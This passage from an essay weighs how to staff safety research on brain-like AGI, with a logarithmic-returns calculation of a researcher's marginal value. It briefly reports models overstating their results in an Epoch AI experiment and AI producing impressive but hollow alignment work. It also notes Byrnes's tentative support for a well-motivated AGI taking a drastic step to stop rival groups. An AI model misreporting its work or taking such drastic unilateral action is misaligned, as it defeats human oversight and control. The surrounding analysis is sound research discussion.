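If safety researchers waited until somebody discovered the algorithm for brain-like AGI, they couldn't start quickly. A group of three that doubled every year would need more than three years to reach 30 people, which is longer than Byrnes expects to have. Some people who take brain-like AGI seriously might still prefer to wait, because researchers would then know what they were dealing with and could run experiments instead of relying on argument. They would also have wasted nothing if the discovery never came. Waiting makes more sense if Greenblatt is right about a slower transition, and more sense for sandboxes, which engineers could build fairly fast, than for social instincts. It also requires the discoverers to tell people, and Byrnes thinks that publishing the algorithm would leave even less time.

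Others would leave the work to AI, but Byrnes sees a problem with this if the AI is brain-like. He thinks that once such an AI is good enough to help with alignment, inventing superintelligence will be much easier for it. An AI that doesn't care about the problem might also produce work that impresses people without solving it. He is happy to take help from LLMs but has expected little of it. In the December 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that he showed them his drafts to catch typos and unexplained jargon, and that their advice was still usually bad.

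Probably the best argument against hiring more people now is that, if the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, a year of human reading in 2027 might be worth only a few days of computing in 2029. But somebody has to judge the results. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models' reports overstated what they had achieved, and the researchers could tell because they had a human method to compare with. Nobody has a correct reward function for brain-like AGI to check results against. *How hard a problem is alignment?* is much more optimistic than Byrnes about LLMs and guesses that the field has done 10 to 20 per cent of the work, but it still argues against letting AGI align itself unsupervised and for more than doubling the field's rate of growth. For brain-like AGI, a sensible compromise would be to train a few people who could tell good AI-written neuroscience from bad.

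A third view is that a few brilliant theorists are enough. A commenter on the same post pointed out that a small number of people account for a large share of scientific publications and citations. A breakthrough like Pearl's work on causation could make a thousand ordinary researchers unnecessary. But nobody knows in advance who will have the idea. If each researcher had a 2 per cent chance of finding it, three would have a 6 per cent chance between them, and 30 would have a 45 per cent chance. Theorists also need critics to catch their mistakes.

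### Where would one more researcher do the most good?

A simple sum helps to compare the two fields. Suppose that each doubling of a field's workforce does the same amount of good, so that going from 10 people to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. Economists call this logarithmic returns. If p is the chance that a field's kind of AGI is the one that arrives, and n is the number of people in the field, then

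value = p × ln(n), and one more person adds about p / n.

A funder might think there is only a 5 per cent chance that AGI will be brain-like and a 95 per cent chance that it will be based on LLMs. About three people work on the safety of brain-like AGI and about 1,000 on the safety of LLMs. If the value of adding one researcher is the probability divided by the number already in the field, it is 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 for brain-like AGI and 0.95 / 1,000 = 0.00095 for LLMs, or about 17.5 times as high for brain-like AGI.

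| Chance of brain-like AGI | People working on it | Advantage of the small field |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 17.5 to 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 53 to 1 |
| 5% | 15 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 1% | 3 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 30%, the outside estimate from 2022 | 3 | 143 to 1 |

At 5 per cent, the advantage would disappear once the small field had about 53 people. So a funder could accept this calculation and still see no reason to build a field of hundreds of people.

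The calculation assumes that doubling the workforce does equal good in both fields, which it probably doesn't. Researchers who work on LLMs can test an idea now on a system that millions of people use. Byrnes can't test his ideas, and he isn't sure that a solution exists. We can allow for this by multiplying each field's value by k, the share of the danger that one doubling would remove if that kind of AGI arrived. If doubling the LLM workforce removed 10 per cent of the danger from LLMs, and doubling the brain-like workforce removed 0.5 per cent of the danger from brain-like AGI, the LLM field would be 20 times as tractable. That would outweigh the 17.5-fold advantage that the calculation gave brain-like AGI, and the next researcher would do 1.14 times as much good working on LLMs. If the LLM field were only 10 times as tractable, the next researcher would still do more good by joining Byrnes.

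Nobody has measured k for either field. A twentyfold difference seems possible for research that aims directly at a complete solution, but less likely for a careful check of Byrnes's neuroscience, which a competent person could finish.

The formula is also least reliable when n is small. As n approaches zero, p / n grows without limit, so the first person to work on any subject, even a pointless one, would be infinitely valuable. Going from one researcher to two counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Because the surveys estimate that the field has between one and five people, the result can change fivefold depending on whom they count.

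One fix is to add a constant, say ten, to both headcounts for outsiders who do partly relevant work, such as neuroscientists who study innate behaviour. The comparison then becomes 0.05 / 13 against 0.95 / 1,010, and the advantage falls from 17.5 to about 4. The formula also can't represent increasing returns, which may occur at first. For example, a lone theorist who gains a neuroscientist and a programmer could become far more than three times as productive. If Herd is right, some people's work counts towards both fields, so the division between them is too sharp.

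Some of these corrections strengthen the case for adding researchers and others weaken it, but together they leave a fairly good case for adding a handful. The case for each one depends on whether a suitable person wants the job and would still be working on brain-like AGI a few years later.

### What developers would find in the literature

If a team at Astera or elsewhere built brain-like AGI in the next few years, noticed the danger in time and looked for help, they would find Byrnes's account of the problem and his two types of plan, with the weaknesses marked. This might save them from several bad ideas, such as rewarding profit or relying on a kind upbringing. They would also find hypotheses about a few social instincts and a vocabulary for discussing reward functions. They could take secure sandboxes, monitoring and tools for looking inside a network from LLM research.

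Developers would not find a reward function they could use. Byrnes thinks the genome builds compassion and respect for norms into people with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, but nobody has written those lines down. He believes they respond to what a person is thinking and not just to what the person does, which would let a programmer reward an honest motive directly instead of rewarding an AGI for not getting caught. At the end of 2025, he hoped to spend the following year working towards pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and identifying which parts developers could test in advance. By July 2026, he had sketched only one motive, pride in being honest.

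The team would also lack an independent check of the neuroscience, so they couldn't be sure which of Byrnes's hypotheses to build on. Even if they managed to give their AGI the right motives, the next group to discover the algorithm might not try to do the same. Byrnes tentatively favours having a well-motivated AGI take some drastic step to stop other groups, which he describes as bad but perhaps less bad than the alternatives.

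A team in this position would have to finish the research itself before a competitor caught up. It could hire help, but only a few people in the world would already know the subject, and the team's sponsor might already employ one of them.
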